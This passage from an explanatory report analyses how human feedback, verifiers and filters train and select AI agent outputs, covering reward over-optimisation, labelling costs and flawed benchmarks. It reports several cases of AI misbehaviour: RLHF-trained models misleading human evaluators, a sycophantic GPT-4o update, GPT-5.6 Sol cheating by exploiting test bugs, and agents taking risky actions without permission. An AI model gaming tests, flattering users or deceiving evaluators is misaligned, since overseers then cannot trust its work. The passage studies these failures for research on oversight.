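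A strict threshold did little harm because a story can continue in many acceptable ways, whereas an agent often has only one or two sound next actions. A filter that blocked a quarter of harmless actions would interrupt a 20-action run about five times. Claude Code's classifier blocks only 0.4% of harmless actions, but it misses a much larger share of the bad ones. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of their result to the strict threshold and say it needs testing on other tasks. Every label went into training the filter, so the experiment didn't test how much they would have helped in training the story model.

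### Learning from the code that people keep

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, tested both uses with current coding agents. They collected 38,241 conversations between users and OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, and divided them into 151,837 segments. Each segment starts with a user's request and ends when the agent says it has finished.

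The main human signal is code survival, the share of a segment's code that remains in the final version merged into the project:

survival = lines still present in the final change / lines the agent added or modified.

If an agent writes 200 lines and 150 remain, survival is 0.75. Developers don't have to rate anything, because they show their judgement by keeping, changing or deleting the code. The signal is imperfect, since people may delete good code when their plans change or keep poor code because nobody noticed its flaws. It is also rare, because the team could calculate survival only when the records showed clearly which segment had produced which code. They did so for 5,349 segments, about 4% of the total.

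To make use of the other 96%, the team defined 24 features of a segment that might indicate success or failure. Thirteen describe problems with the agent's work, such as misunderstanding the request, skipping tests or repeating a failed action. Nine describe the user's reaction, including overall sentiment, corrections and requests to undo the work. The last two concern faults in the computing environment. OpenAI's o3 model labelled the features from the conversation, without data on whether the code survived.

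A 4-billion-parameter verifier then learned to predict both the features and code survival. In the best version, a segment counted as successful only if all its code survived. On held-out real segments, this verifier's AUC was 0.69, well above chance but with many errors remaining.

The features predicted success differently in real use and on benchmarks. On SWE-bench, runs with an incomplete implementation or too little testing were 21 percentage points less likely to succeed. In real use, these problems made almost no difference to the recorded outcome. Segments with a request to remove or revert the work were 13 points less likely to count as successes. Segments in which the agent took risky actions without permission were 5 points *more* likely to count as successes, so code survival evidently doesn't measure every kind of harm that a user would care about.

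### What the OpenHands verifier adds at run time

For the selection test, Wang and colleagues used four runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four by Claude Opus 4.5 on each of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. They reported selection results for the 148 tasks on which some of the eight runs succeeded and others failed. The choice of run can't affect the result on the other tasks.

| How the system chose one of eight runs | Success on the 148 mixed tasks |
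|---|---|
| At random | 57.9% |
| Verifier trained only on benchmark runs | 45.6% |
| Verifier trained on real use, predicting survival only | 63.6% |
| Verifier trained on real use, predicting survival and features | 73.8% |

The best verifier's gain of 15.9 points is large, but it applies to fewer than a third of the tasks and comes to about 4.7 points over all 500. This agrees with another comparison in the study, apparently over the full set, in which success rose from 73.2% to 77.8%. The verifier captured about 38% of the gain that perfect selection would have achieved.

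Some of this gain may come from the verifier recognising which model produced a run. When it chose among four runs by a single model, it beat random choice by only 3.9 points for Sonnet and 2.6 for Opus, compared with 14.8 for four runs from the mixed pool. The sets of mixed tasks may differ, so these figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is wide. If Opus was the better model, the verifier could do well on the mixed pool by favouring its runs, and a team could get the same benefit by using only Opus. Comparing the verifier with an Opus-only policy would show how much it adds.

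The features seem to have made the verifier more dependable across models. Without them, it gained 7.0 points on Sonnet's runs but did 8.1 points worse than random on Opus's. There were probably too few survival labels for the verifier to learn from them alone how to recognize good work from any model.

The verifier trained only on benchmark runs did 12.3 points worse than random choice on the mixed pool. It also predicted code survival slightly worse than chance, with an AUC of 0.45. Wang and colleagues conclude that real-world feedback is necessary. This seems right for predicting what users will keep, but too strong for choosing runs that pass tests, because the benchmark-only verifier may have had too little training data. It learned from 4,238 runs, and Shum and colleagues found that selection could become unreliable with fewer than about 5,000.

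*SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* (Wang, 2025) describes an earlier OpenHands verifier, with 32 billion parameters, that learned from test results. Using it to choose among five runs raised success on SWE-bench Verified from 60.6% to 66.4%. Its training gave each action credit for the final result, reduced by 1% for every step between the action and the end, so an action 50 steps before a success received about 0.61 of full credit. The two verifiers differ in size, training method and data, so the later one's failure doesn't show that test labels are useless for training a selector.

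### Stopping at the first good run

The same verifier can also be used as a filter that accepts a run or triggers a retry. Wang and colleagues accepted the first run that scored above 0.5, with a limit of eight attempts. On the 148 mixed tasks, this beat random choice by 17.7 points and took 1.35 attempts on average. Over all 500 tasks, the gain would be about 5.2 points.

They describe this as an 83% saving in attempts compared with always producing eight. But picking one of eight runs at random succeeds no more often than running the agent once. The filter uses 35% more attempts than a single run on these tasks, which is still worth it if the gain is real.

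The gains from early stopping may overstate how much the verifiers help. Early stopping added at least 12.8 points with every verifier in the study, including two that did worse than random when choosing the best of eight outputs. Giving a wrong output the top score does more harm in best-of-n selection than with a fixed threshold, but the gains with these weak verifiers were large enough that some of the improvement may come from the test procedure.

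### Using the same judgements to choose training examples

Wang and colleagues also used code survival and the verifier to choose what an agent should imitate. They trained three copies of Qwen3-Coder-30B, each on a different set of 3,673 segments of real use. One set was chosen at random, one contained the segments the verifier scored highest, and one contained only segments whose code had survived in full.

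| Training examples | SWE-bench Verified tasks solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 233 | 46.6% |
| Random segments | 231 | 46.2% |
| Segments the verifier selected | 239 | 47.8% |
| Segments whose code survived | 252 | 50.4% |

Imitating random segments didn't help, so the choice of examples matters more than just having examples from real users. With the verifier's choices, the agent solved six more tasks than the base model, which is too few to be confident of an improvement. If 17.3% of tasks changed result between runs, as they did for GPT-5 mini on *ComponentBench*, two equally good agents would typically differ by about nine tasks out of 500.

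The 19-task gain from training on surviving code is better evidence, though it could still be luck because each dataset had only one training run. The gain may also come from training on segments that produced code, whether or not that code survived. A segment has a survival score only if the agent produced code that the team could trace to it, whereas the random set could include questions, false starts and conversations that never led to a code change. Training on a random sample of segments with survival scores would show how much of the gain came from survival itself.

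On these figures, the verifier was more useful for selecting runs, where it added about 4.6 points, than for selecting training data, where it added 1.2. However, the two tests used different agents, and the run-time gain required eight runs per task, while the trained agent needed only one. Choosing training data by the human signal itself worked better than choosing it by the verifier's prediction of that signal. A team that has outcomes for a few thousand pieces of work would probably do better to train its agent to imitate the successful ones and use the verifier on work without known outcomes.

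The older experiments suggest something similar. Human judgements seem more useful for training a selector when a system can make many attempts and discard them safely. If it has only one attempt, training the agent gives the larger gain, because a selector has nothing to choose from and a filter can only reject that attempt.

### Filtering runs before training

Filtering training examples has become a way to build agents with very little human labour. *Fara-7B* (Awadallah, Lara and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft model that operates a web browser from screenshots. Its training data came from larger models that generated tasks for real websites and attempted them. People checked how well the filter worked, but they didn't demonstrate the tasks or grade every run.

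The filter consisted of three prompted language models. The first read the actions and final answer and judged whether they fitted the request. The second wrote a list of criteria for the task and passed runs that earned at least 80% of the points. The third checked the most informative screenshots for claims that the pages didn't support, such as a calorie count missing from the recipe. The team also removed runs that kept repeating themselves, which accounted for up to a quarter of completed runs on tasks with several items to buy.

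After filtering, the team had about 145,000 runs, each costing roughly $1 to produce and check. The filter agreed with human judgements 83.3% of the time, accepting 16.7% of failed runs and rejecting 18.4% of successful ones. At these rates, about 83% of the accepted runs would be right if half of all runs were right, but only 35% if one in ten were. Mistakes are therefore likely to be most common in the training data for the hardest tasks. For flight bookings, only about a fifth of the runs that finished or reached the step limit passed the filter, compared with over 90% on one set of simpler tasks.

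Fara-7B succeeded on 73.5% of tasks in WebVoyager, a benchmark that uses live websites, while UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which is based on the same Qwen model, succeeded on 66.4%. An automatic judge scored both models. Human evaluators who checked Fara-7B's runs on the same benchmark put its success rate at 62%. The comparison with UI-TARS can't isolate the value of filtering, because the two models learned from different data. Comparing Fara-7B with a second copy trained on unfiltered runs would be a better test.

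### When training can replace the filter

In principle, a model can learn to produce what a filter would let through. Suppose that the agent produces output y with probability π(y), and the filter accepts it with probability A(y). Retrying until the filter accepts something returns y with probability

π(y)A(y) / Z,

where Z is the share of all outputs that the filter accepts. If the agent learned to imitate the accepted outputs perfectly, it would produce the same distribution with a single attempt. This is also the solution to the KL-penalised training objective when β is 1 and the reward is log A(y).

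Suppose the refund agent, which looks up the order half the time, has a filter that accepts 90% of right actions and 20% of wrong ones. As calculated earlier, 82% of the accepted actions are then right. An agent that imitated these accepted actions perfectly would look up the order 82% of the time without a filter. The other 18% of the time, it would repeat the wrong actions that the filter had accepted.

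Once an agent has been trained on a filter's judgements, using the same filter to check its outputs may add little. If the filter always gives the same result for the same output, an agent that had learned perfectly would produce only outputs that the filter accepts. Real agents learn less completely, so the filter can still help. For example, the coding agent that Xu and colleagues trained on R4P's judgements still improved when R4P also selected among its patches.

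Training works best when the agent can already see the information a filter would use. Fara-7B, for example, was trained to stop at critical points, which Awadallah and colleagues define as steps that need the user's permission, such as entering personal details, sending a message or completing a purchase. During data generation, a supervising model checked for critical points after each action and could force the browsing model to stop by disabling every other action. This led the browsing model to write out why it had to stop. Fara-7B learned from these examples and operates without the supervisor. Payment pages are easy to recognize by sight, so a screenshot gives the model most of what it needs.

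But a screenshot can't show that a command will delete three database tables, or that a patch will fail a test nobody has run yet. A filter that runs the test or tries the command in a sandbox gets new information. Training the agent on the filter's past results can teach it to avoid commands that often cause trouble, but it still has to guess whether the next command will.

Rare failures are also hard to remove through training. If an agent makes a certain mistake once in 10,000 runs, a dataset the size of Fara-7B's would contain about 15 examples of it. Removing them would hardly change what the model learns and would leave no examples showing that the action is wrong. A team can collect or write more examples, as Redwood's contractors did, but those may be more useful for training a classifier that checks every action for that mistake.

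Rules that change are easier to keep outside the model. GopherCite's operators could make it refuse more or fewer questions by changing a threshold, without retraining it. Similarly, a shop that lowers its limit for automatic refunds can update an external check the same day, but an agent trained on the old limit may keep applying it.

A rule that allows no exceptions also needs a check at run time. Training makes Fara-7B likely to stop before a purchase, but it may not stop on a page unlike those in its training data. If the harness blocks each payment until the user confirms it, no model output can complete a purchase without that confirmation.

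## What happens when the judge is wrong?

When an agent asks the user to confirm a payment, the user can still approve a bad one by mistake. Training and selection also depend on a judge. Both make an output more common if the judge scores it highly, even when the score is wrong.

If a team keeps optimising against an imperfect judge, the judge's score tends to keep rising while the true quality of the outputs peaks and then falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, a reward model may learn to prefer length because longer answers were better among the outputs that people compared. Training then keeps making answers longer after the extra length has stopped helping.

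### How true quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for tracking true quality, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised a GPT-3 model against a smaller reward model and used the large one to measure the true score.

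Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and let R be the gain in true score. The formulas that fitted best were

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the reward model. β measures how quickly the reward model's errors reduce the gain, and is unrelated to the KL penalty. For best-of-n, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance.

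With invented constants of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n formula gives these results:

| Samples (n) | KL divergence | Gain in true score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.99 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 |

Eight samples give most of the gain, and the decline after the peak is slow because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of samples. Gao and colleagues chose their formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

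Few teams could afford 1,000 complete agent runs per task, so best-of-n will often stop before the true score peaks, unless the judge is poor. Training has no similar limit. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, than best-of-n did for the same improvement. Reinforcement learning also reached a somewhat higher true score before declining.

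The KL penalty is meant to limit drift, but in these experiments it only had the same effect as stopping training earlier. The true score depended on how far the model had moved, with or without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. Removing the separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that, when GPT-4 judges the outputs, the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences.

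### More labels and fresher labels

More human labels make a reward model harder to exploit, but with diminishing returns. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, Gao and colleagues' reward models did little better than chance. Above that, more data raised the true score and reduced over-optimisation. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference.

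*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026) gives a newer formula, in which performance grows roughly in proportion to

√(min{log M, K}),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the team allows. It fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model in the role of the human labellers and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. If the labels are the limiting factor, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 improves performance by only about 12%. If K is the limiting factor, more labels add nothing.

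The timing of new labels also matters, because a reward model is less accurate on outputs unlike the ones people compared. Labelling the current model's outputs and retraining the reward model should help. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, splitting training over a distance d into k rounds, each with fresh labels, adds β·d·log k to the true score. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the largest gain from a single round is 1.36, and two rounds covering the same distance would raise it to 2.30.

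However, this result comes from a derivation, not an experiment. It assumes that the constants stay the same in every round and that the distances simply add up, and Gao and colleagues expect it to fail when rounds become very short. Cursor's practice of collecting new reactions every few hours follows the same logic, but its published tests don't isolate the benefit of fresh data.

### How many samples are too many?

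Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain why best-of-n gets worse after a certain point. If scores run from 0 to 1, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the selected output falls short of a right one by at most

C/n + √(n·ε²).

C is 1/p, where p is the probability that the language model produces a correct output, and ε² is the reward model's average squared error on the language model's ordinary outputs. The first term shrinks as the sample grows because a larger sample is more likely to contain a correct output. The second term grows because a larger sample is also more likely to contain a rare output that the reward model badly overrates.

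The two terms balance when n is around (C/ε)^(2/3), so halving the reward model's typical error raises the best n by only about 60%. A developer usually knows neither C nor ε, and Huang and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to tell where the decline begins, especially for a single prompt.

Suppose an agent is right 10% of the time, and the reward model gives right outputs 0.8 and almost all wrong outputs 0.2. One output in 1,000 is wrong but scores a perfect 1.0. Best-of-n then returns a right output this often:

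| Samples | Right output returned |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 8 | 57% |
| 45 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 5,000 | under 1% |

The simplest remedy is to cap n. In this example, any cap between about 30 and 80 works well. A team could find a sensible cap by drawing many samples on a few hundred tasks with trusted answers and checking where the success rate stops rising. Stroebl and colleagues' limit of five attempts suggests that the cap may be low.

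Huang and colleagues propose a different selection rule, InferenceTimePessimism, that doesn't depend on a well-chosen n. Instead of always returning the output with the highest score, it gives each output a weight of

max(0, (score − λ)/β)

and multiplies the output's original probability by that weight. In this formula, β sets how cautious the rule is, and λ is the value that makes the average weight 1. The system approximates this by drawing samples and accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight.

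With β at 0.05 in the example above, λ is about 0.31. Right outputs get a weight of 9.9 and the overrated output gets 13.9. The overrated output has a higher weight, but it is so rare that the system returns it only 1.4% of the time and returns a right output the other 98.6%. Drawing more samples doesn't change these odds. But the rule needs a suitable β. With β at 0.0001, it would return the overrated output every time, given enough samples.

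Huang and colleagues tested the rule on Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, with up to 8,192 samples per question. On GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, accuracy changed as follows compared with using a single answer:

| Reward model | Best-of-n | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1% | +12.0% |
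| Armo-RM (7 billion) | +13.1% | +12.4% |

The rule prevented the damage from the weakest reward model but made little difference with the better ones. Across all the tests, many differences were not statistically significant, and the comparison used the best β for each case. Improving the judge brought a much larger gain than improving the selection rule. Huang and colleagues expect their rule to help more when the grading covers the whole solution and not only the final answer. That would be closer to an agent's work, but they left the test for later.

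### When people approve what looks right

New labels and a careful selection rule can correct a reward model only if the people who provide the labels judge correctly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's mistakes harder for people to see.

The study used two tasks with known answers and sampled 250 questions for each. In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its answer. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, another 7-billion-parameter model wrote a Python program. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, and could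 write and run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct decisions and didn't know whether an output came from before or after the training.

The reading model was trained in separate runs against two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from different models. There were too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for the coding task, so the model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This matched what the evaluators did, since they mostly wrote a few simple tests.

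| | Reading, specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three runs, so nearly all the extra approval was mistaken. After training with the specific reward, the evaluators did worse than chance. They spent as much time as before and wrote slightly more tests in programming, so they had not become careless. The trained reading model produced more consistent arguments and more convincing false evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its wrong programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote.

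The programming result implies that human approval is a much weaker filter after training. If people approve 80% of correct programs both before and after training, then by the odds rule used earlier for other verifiers, their approval multiplies the odds that a program is correct by 2.7 before training but only by 1.7 afterwards.

The models were small, and the evaluators had little time. Even before the models were trained on these rewards, the evaluators were wrong on over 40% of the reading questions, so they would have been easy to mislead. The programming run also used automatic tests as its reward, so it is better evidence about weak tests than about human feedback. But Wen and colleagues did not design the rewards to encourage deception, and the general reward came from a widely used source of preferences.

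Rewarding true correctness is one possible remedy. When the researchers trained models this way, accuracy improved and the models' wrong outputs misled people far less often. A detector that uses a model's internal activations could find flaws that researchers had deliberately trained into a model, but it did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' models.

### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

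OpenAI had a related failure in ChatGPT, which had a very large number of users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later.

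The GPT‑4o update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings probably added to the sycophancy because people sometimes favour an agreeable answer. OpenAI does not quantify how much each change contributed. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

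OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the sycophantic update. Automatic evaluations looked good, though none measured sycophancy, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users. The A/B test was poorly suited to catching sycophancy because it measured users' ratings and preferences, and training had just rewarded the model for pleasing users.

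An agent that issues refunds could go wrong in the same way. Customers who receive a refund they aren't entitled to will probably rate the conversation highly, and an A/B test of customer satisfaction would show an improvement. To find the mistake, the shop would need a judge with different information, such as someone who compares the refunds with its policy.

OpenAI's remedy was to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results look good, and to add tests for sycophancy. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing by experts. The company published no figures on how well these changes work, but the testers were at least right to have doubts in April, when the other measures missed the problem.

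### Tests that reject correct work

Automatic tests can also be wrong, although flattery doesn't affect them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description for 59.4% of the 138.

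- In 35.5%, the tests required details of one particular solution. One test imported a function by a name that the problem description never mentioned, so valid solutions without that name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't ask for. One description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a code change that fixed three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

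The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model found hard. It comes to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. The *SWE-bench Verified* page from Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own tests of models, gives an earlier estimate of 5–10% for the full set and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

These flaws affect the SWE-bench Verified selection results described earlier. GPT-5.4 nano's coverage may have stalled near 79% partly because the tests for some of the remaining tasks reject nearly every valid patch. The flaws can also distort measures of reliability. If no reasonable patch can pass a task's tests, the agent fails every time, which raises outcome consistency and lowers pass^k regardless of how reliable the agent is.

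In a product, a filter that relies on such tests can do worse than no filter if the tests accept wrong patches more often than right ones. The best protection is to have people check the tests against the request before trusting them, but this is difficult even for specialists. SWE-bench Verified came from such a review, in which three experts checked each problem. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken too.

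### Runs that pass without doing the task

Tests can also accept a run in which the model avoided the task. METR (2026) encountered this when it tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

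| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. A filter that relies only on the tests would count cheating runs as successes.

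Retrying makes this worse on difficult tasks. Suppose an agent solves a task properly in 5% of runs, passes by cheating in 2%, and fails the rest. A filter that retries until the tests pass will return a cheating run 29% of the time. If the agent solves a harder task properly in only 0.1% of runs and still cheats in 2%, the figure is 95%. A high pass rate after many attempts on a very hard task is therefore a reason to inspect the accepted runs. Using the same tests as a training reward would also make cheating more frequent, since training reinforces whatever passes.

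Hidden tests solve part of the problem, because an agent can't tailor its work to tests it has never seen. They also give a developer an independent measure, as Stroebl and colleagues' larger test suites did. The developer can compare the pass rate on the hidden tests with the rate on the tests used for training or selection, much as Gao and colleagues compared two reward models. If the hidden-test rate stalls while the other keeps rising, the agent is over-optimising.

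The tests have to stay hidden, though. SWE-bench Verified hides its tests from the agent, but the code and the original fixes are public. OpenAI found that every frontier model it examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some of the tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible, and in one case it used knowledge of a later release of the software in its reasoning. OpenAI now favours privately written tasks, which cost more to produce. Hidden tests must also check only for what the request states, or they will reject valid work, as the audited tests did.

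A separate cheating detector can help filter outputs, but if the developer also used it as a training reward, it would become another judge that the model could over-optimise against. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt, but warns that if later models show much less misbehaviour, they may only have learned to avoid detection.

### Using several judges, and declining to answer

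Requiring two judges to agree helps only if they make different mistakes. For example, suppose an agent is right half the time and two judges each accept 90% of its right outputs and 20% of its wrong ones. The system returns an output if both judges accept it, rejects it if neither does, and sends it to a person if the judges disagree.

| | Returned outputs that are right | Outputs sent to a person |
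|---|---|---|
| One judge | 82% | none |
| Two judges with independent errors | 95% | 25% |
| Two judges, where the second accepts 80% of the wrong outputs the first accepts | 84% | 13% |

When two judges make the same errors, the second adds almost nothing, and because they disagree less often, the system looks more certain than it should. Language models used as judges can come close to this, as Iyengar's did on MATH-500.

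A test suite and a model that reads the code differ more from each other, and Shum and colleagues' agent did best when trained with both. But two different judges can still miss the same mistakes. In Anthropic's study of dangerous commands, the human testers caught almost nothing that the classifier missed.

A system can abstain by sending disagreements to a person or by returning nothing when the best score is too low. Refusing to answer when scores were low raised GopherCite's share of good answers, but abstention depends on the judge being less confident when it is wrong. An output that the judge overrates can still pass the threshold, and a stricter threshold can make matters worse by removing correct outputs with slightly lower scores. People can also be confident when they are wrong. After the reading model was trained, Wen and colleagues' evaluators more often marked its wrong answers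 as correct with complete confidence.

Abstention also removes results where they are most needed. When METR left out the cheating runs, it had no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for its estimate. A product that returns only undisputed results may likewise return nothing for its hardest requests, leaving that work to a person.

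## What do the two methods cost?

Handing the hardest requests to a person is expensive, and so are the methods that reduce the need for it. Training on human feedback costs most at the start, when people label examples and the developer trains the model. After that, each run costs about as much as it did before training. Output selection takes less preparation but adds to the cost of every task, because the system generates more outputs than it uses and has to check them.

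Training therefore tends to be cheaper for agents that handle many tasks. Suppose labels and training cost $50,000, and a filter that prevents just as many errors adds $1 to the cost of each task. Training becomes cheaper after 50,000 tasks. An agent that handles 1,000 tasks a day reaches that number in 50 days, but one that handles 20 a day needs almost seven years, and its developer will probably have replaced the model several times by then.

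Selection suits rare, expensive errors better than training does. If one task in 10,000 causes a $100,000 loss, the average loss is $10 per task. A $0.10 check that stops four in five of these errors prevents an average of $8 in losses per task, not counting the cost of false alarms, however few tasks there are. To collect 100 examples of the same error for training, reviewers would have to read about a million ordinary runs.

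### The price of a human judgement

The 21 evaluators in *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) took just under a minute to judge each short comparison, or about six minutes when they explained their reasons aloud. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), comparing two long answers took seven minutes.

Agent runs take longer to review. Annotators for *Counsel* (2026) needed about 20 minutes to review a *τ-bench* run in which a model had flagged possible errors. The experts in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) needed 31 minutes for runs that averaged 33 steps. According to *MAADBench* (2026), an earlier dataset, TRAIL, took 115 person-minutes per run because four more people checked the first annotator's work.

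Recording new demonstrations takes the most work. For *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026), professional annotators spent four hours designing and recording each long desktop task, and reviewing it took another 3.15 hours. The 850 recordings took 6,077.5 hours including review, against an original estimate of 1,960.

The table gives the cost of 5,000 items, roughly the minimum that Shum and colleagues' verifiers needed to select reliably. It uses the rate of $20 an hour that *MAADBench* assumes.

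| What people do | Time per item | Cost of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Make a simple judgement | 57 seconds | $1,600 |
| Compare two long answers | 7 minutes | $11,600 |
| Review flagged errors in a customer-service run | 20 minutes | $33,300 |
| Find the failure in a 33-step run | 31 minutes | $51,700 |
| Annotate a run, with four further checks | 115 minutes | $191,700 |
| Record and review a long desktop task | 7.15 hours | $715,000 |

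Experts usually charge more than $20 an hour. At $100 an hour, the 31-minute judgements would cost about $258,000. One judgement per run may also be too few, because pairs of annotators in *LongRCA Bench* (2026) chose the same faulty step only 40.3% of the time.

Some annotation methods get more from people's time. Marking the good and bad passages in two long answers took 9% longer than comparing the answers but produced about ten training pairs instead of one. For *Failure as a Process* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 drafted annotations for 1,794 coding-agent runs, and two people then checked each run and decided the final labels.

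Updating the model can be a small part of the total cost. In *Balancing the Budget* (2025), training an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples took about an hour on a GPU that rents for $1.75 an hour. Having people label those examples would cost $5,000 to $10,000, at the paper's estimate of $0.50 to $1.00 per label. Agents also need runs to learn from, and Fara-7B's 145,000 runs cost about $145,000 to produce and check.

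### Could a model do the labelling?

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, compared what the same money buys from people and from models. They estimated that a human preference label costs $1.30, while an example that one model writes and another labels costs one to two cents. For a helpfulness task, $1,000 therefore buys 769 human examples or about 98,000 synthetic ones. They trained three open models on each kind of data, first by imitation and then with DPO.

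Synthetic data did at least as well as human labels at every budget up to $1,000. With $13,000 of human labels, two of the three models beat their best synthetic result on helpfulness, but none did on summarisation. A small number of human labels could make a model worse. One model's summaries beat the reference summaries 41% of the time before training, 20% after $300 of human labels, and 42% after $7,800.

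A language model judged these results, and it may favour data labelled by another model. In a small check, the judge agreed with two people about as often as they agreed with each other. The tasks also required only short text answers, so the study can't be used to estimate the price at which synthetic labels could replace expert judgements of long agent runs.

### Labels go out of date

A new model or harness can fail in new ways. *MAADBench* warns that detectors trained on earlier runs may then get worse, so a developer may have to collect labels again. This affects trained verifiers as well as trained agents. A team that spends $33,300 on labels every three months spends about $133,000 a year.

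Collecting labels also takes time. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons a week, at $0.10 to $0.70 per comparison. The whole effort took about nine months, and a developer could release another model in that time.

### Reviewers are in short supply

Developers' reactions to the code they already review at work can serve as feedback, but the supply is limited. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows this limit in a study of 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer within a year.

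The company approached the target in April 2026. By then it had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load per reviewer had doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

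As reviewers handled more code, approvals without comment roughly doubled, but the median reviewer still commented on about three reviews a month. A silent approval is weak evidence that anyone read the code closely, so an agent trained on merged changes could be learning from code that nobody carefully judged.

The company's spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. Developers averaged about 44 pull requests each in the final month, so the spending came to roughly $19 per pull request, not counting anyone's time.

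He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, but this measure misses many defects. The company placed no limit on AI spending, so other companies may see different results. In open-source AI projects, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that the human review rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for AI-written pull requests than for others, but this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor.

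### CodeMonkeys: a complete bill for selection

Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *CodeMonkeys*, published the model costs of a selection system at every stage. The system attempted all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified as follows:

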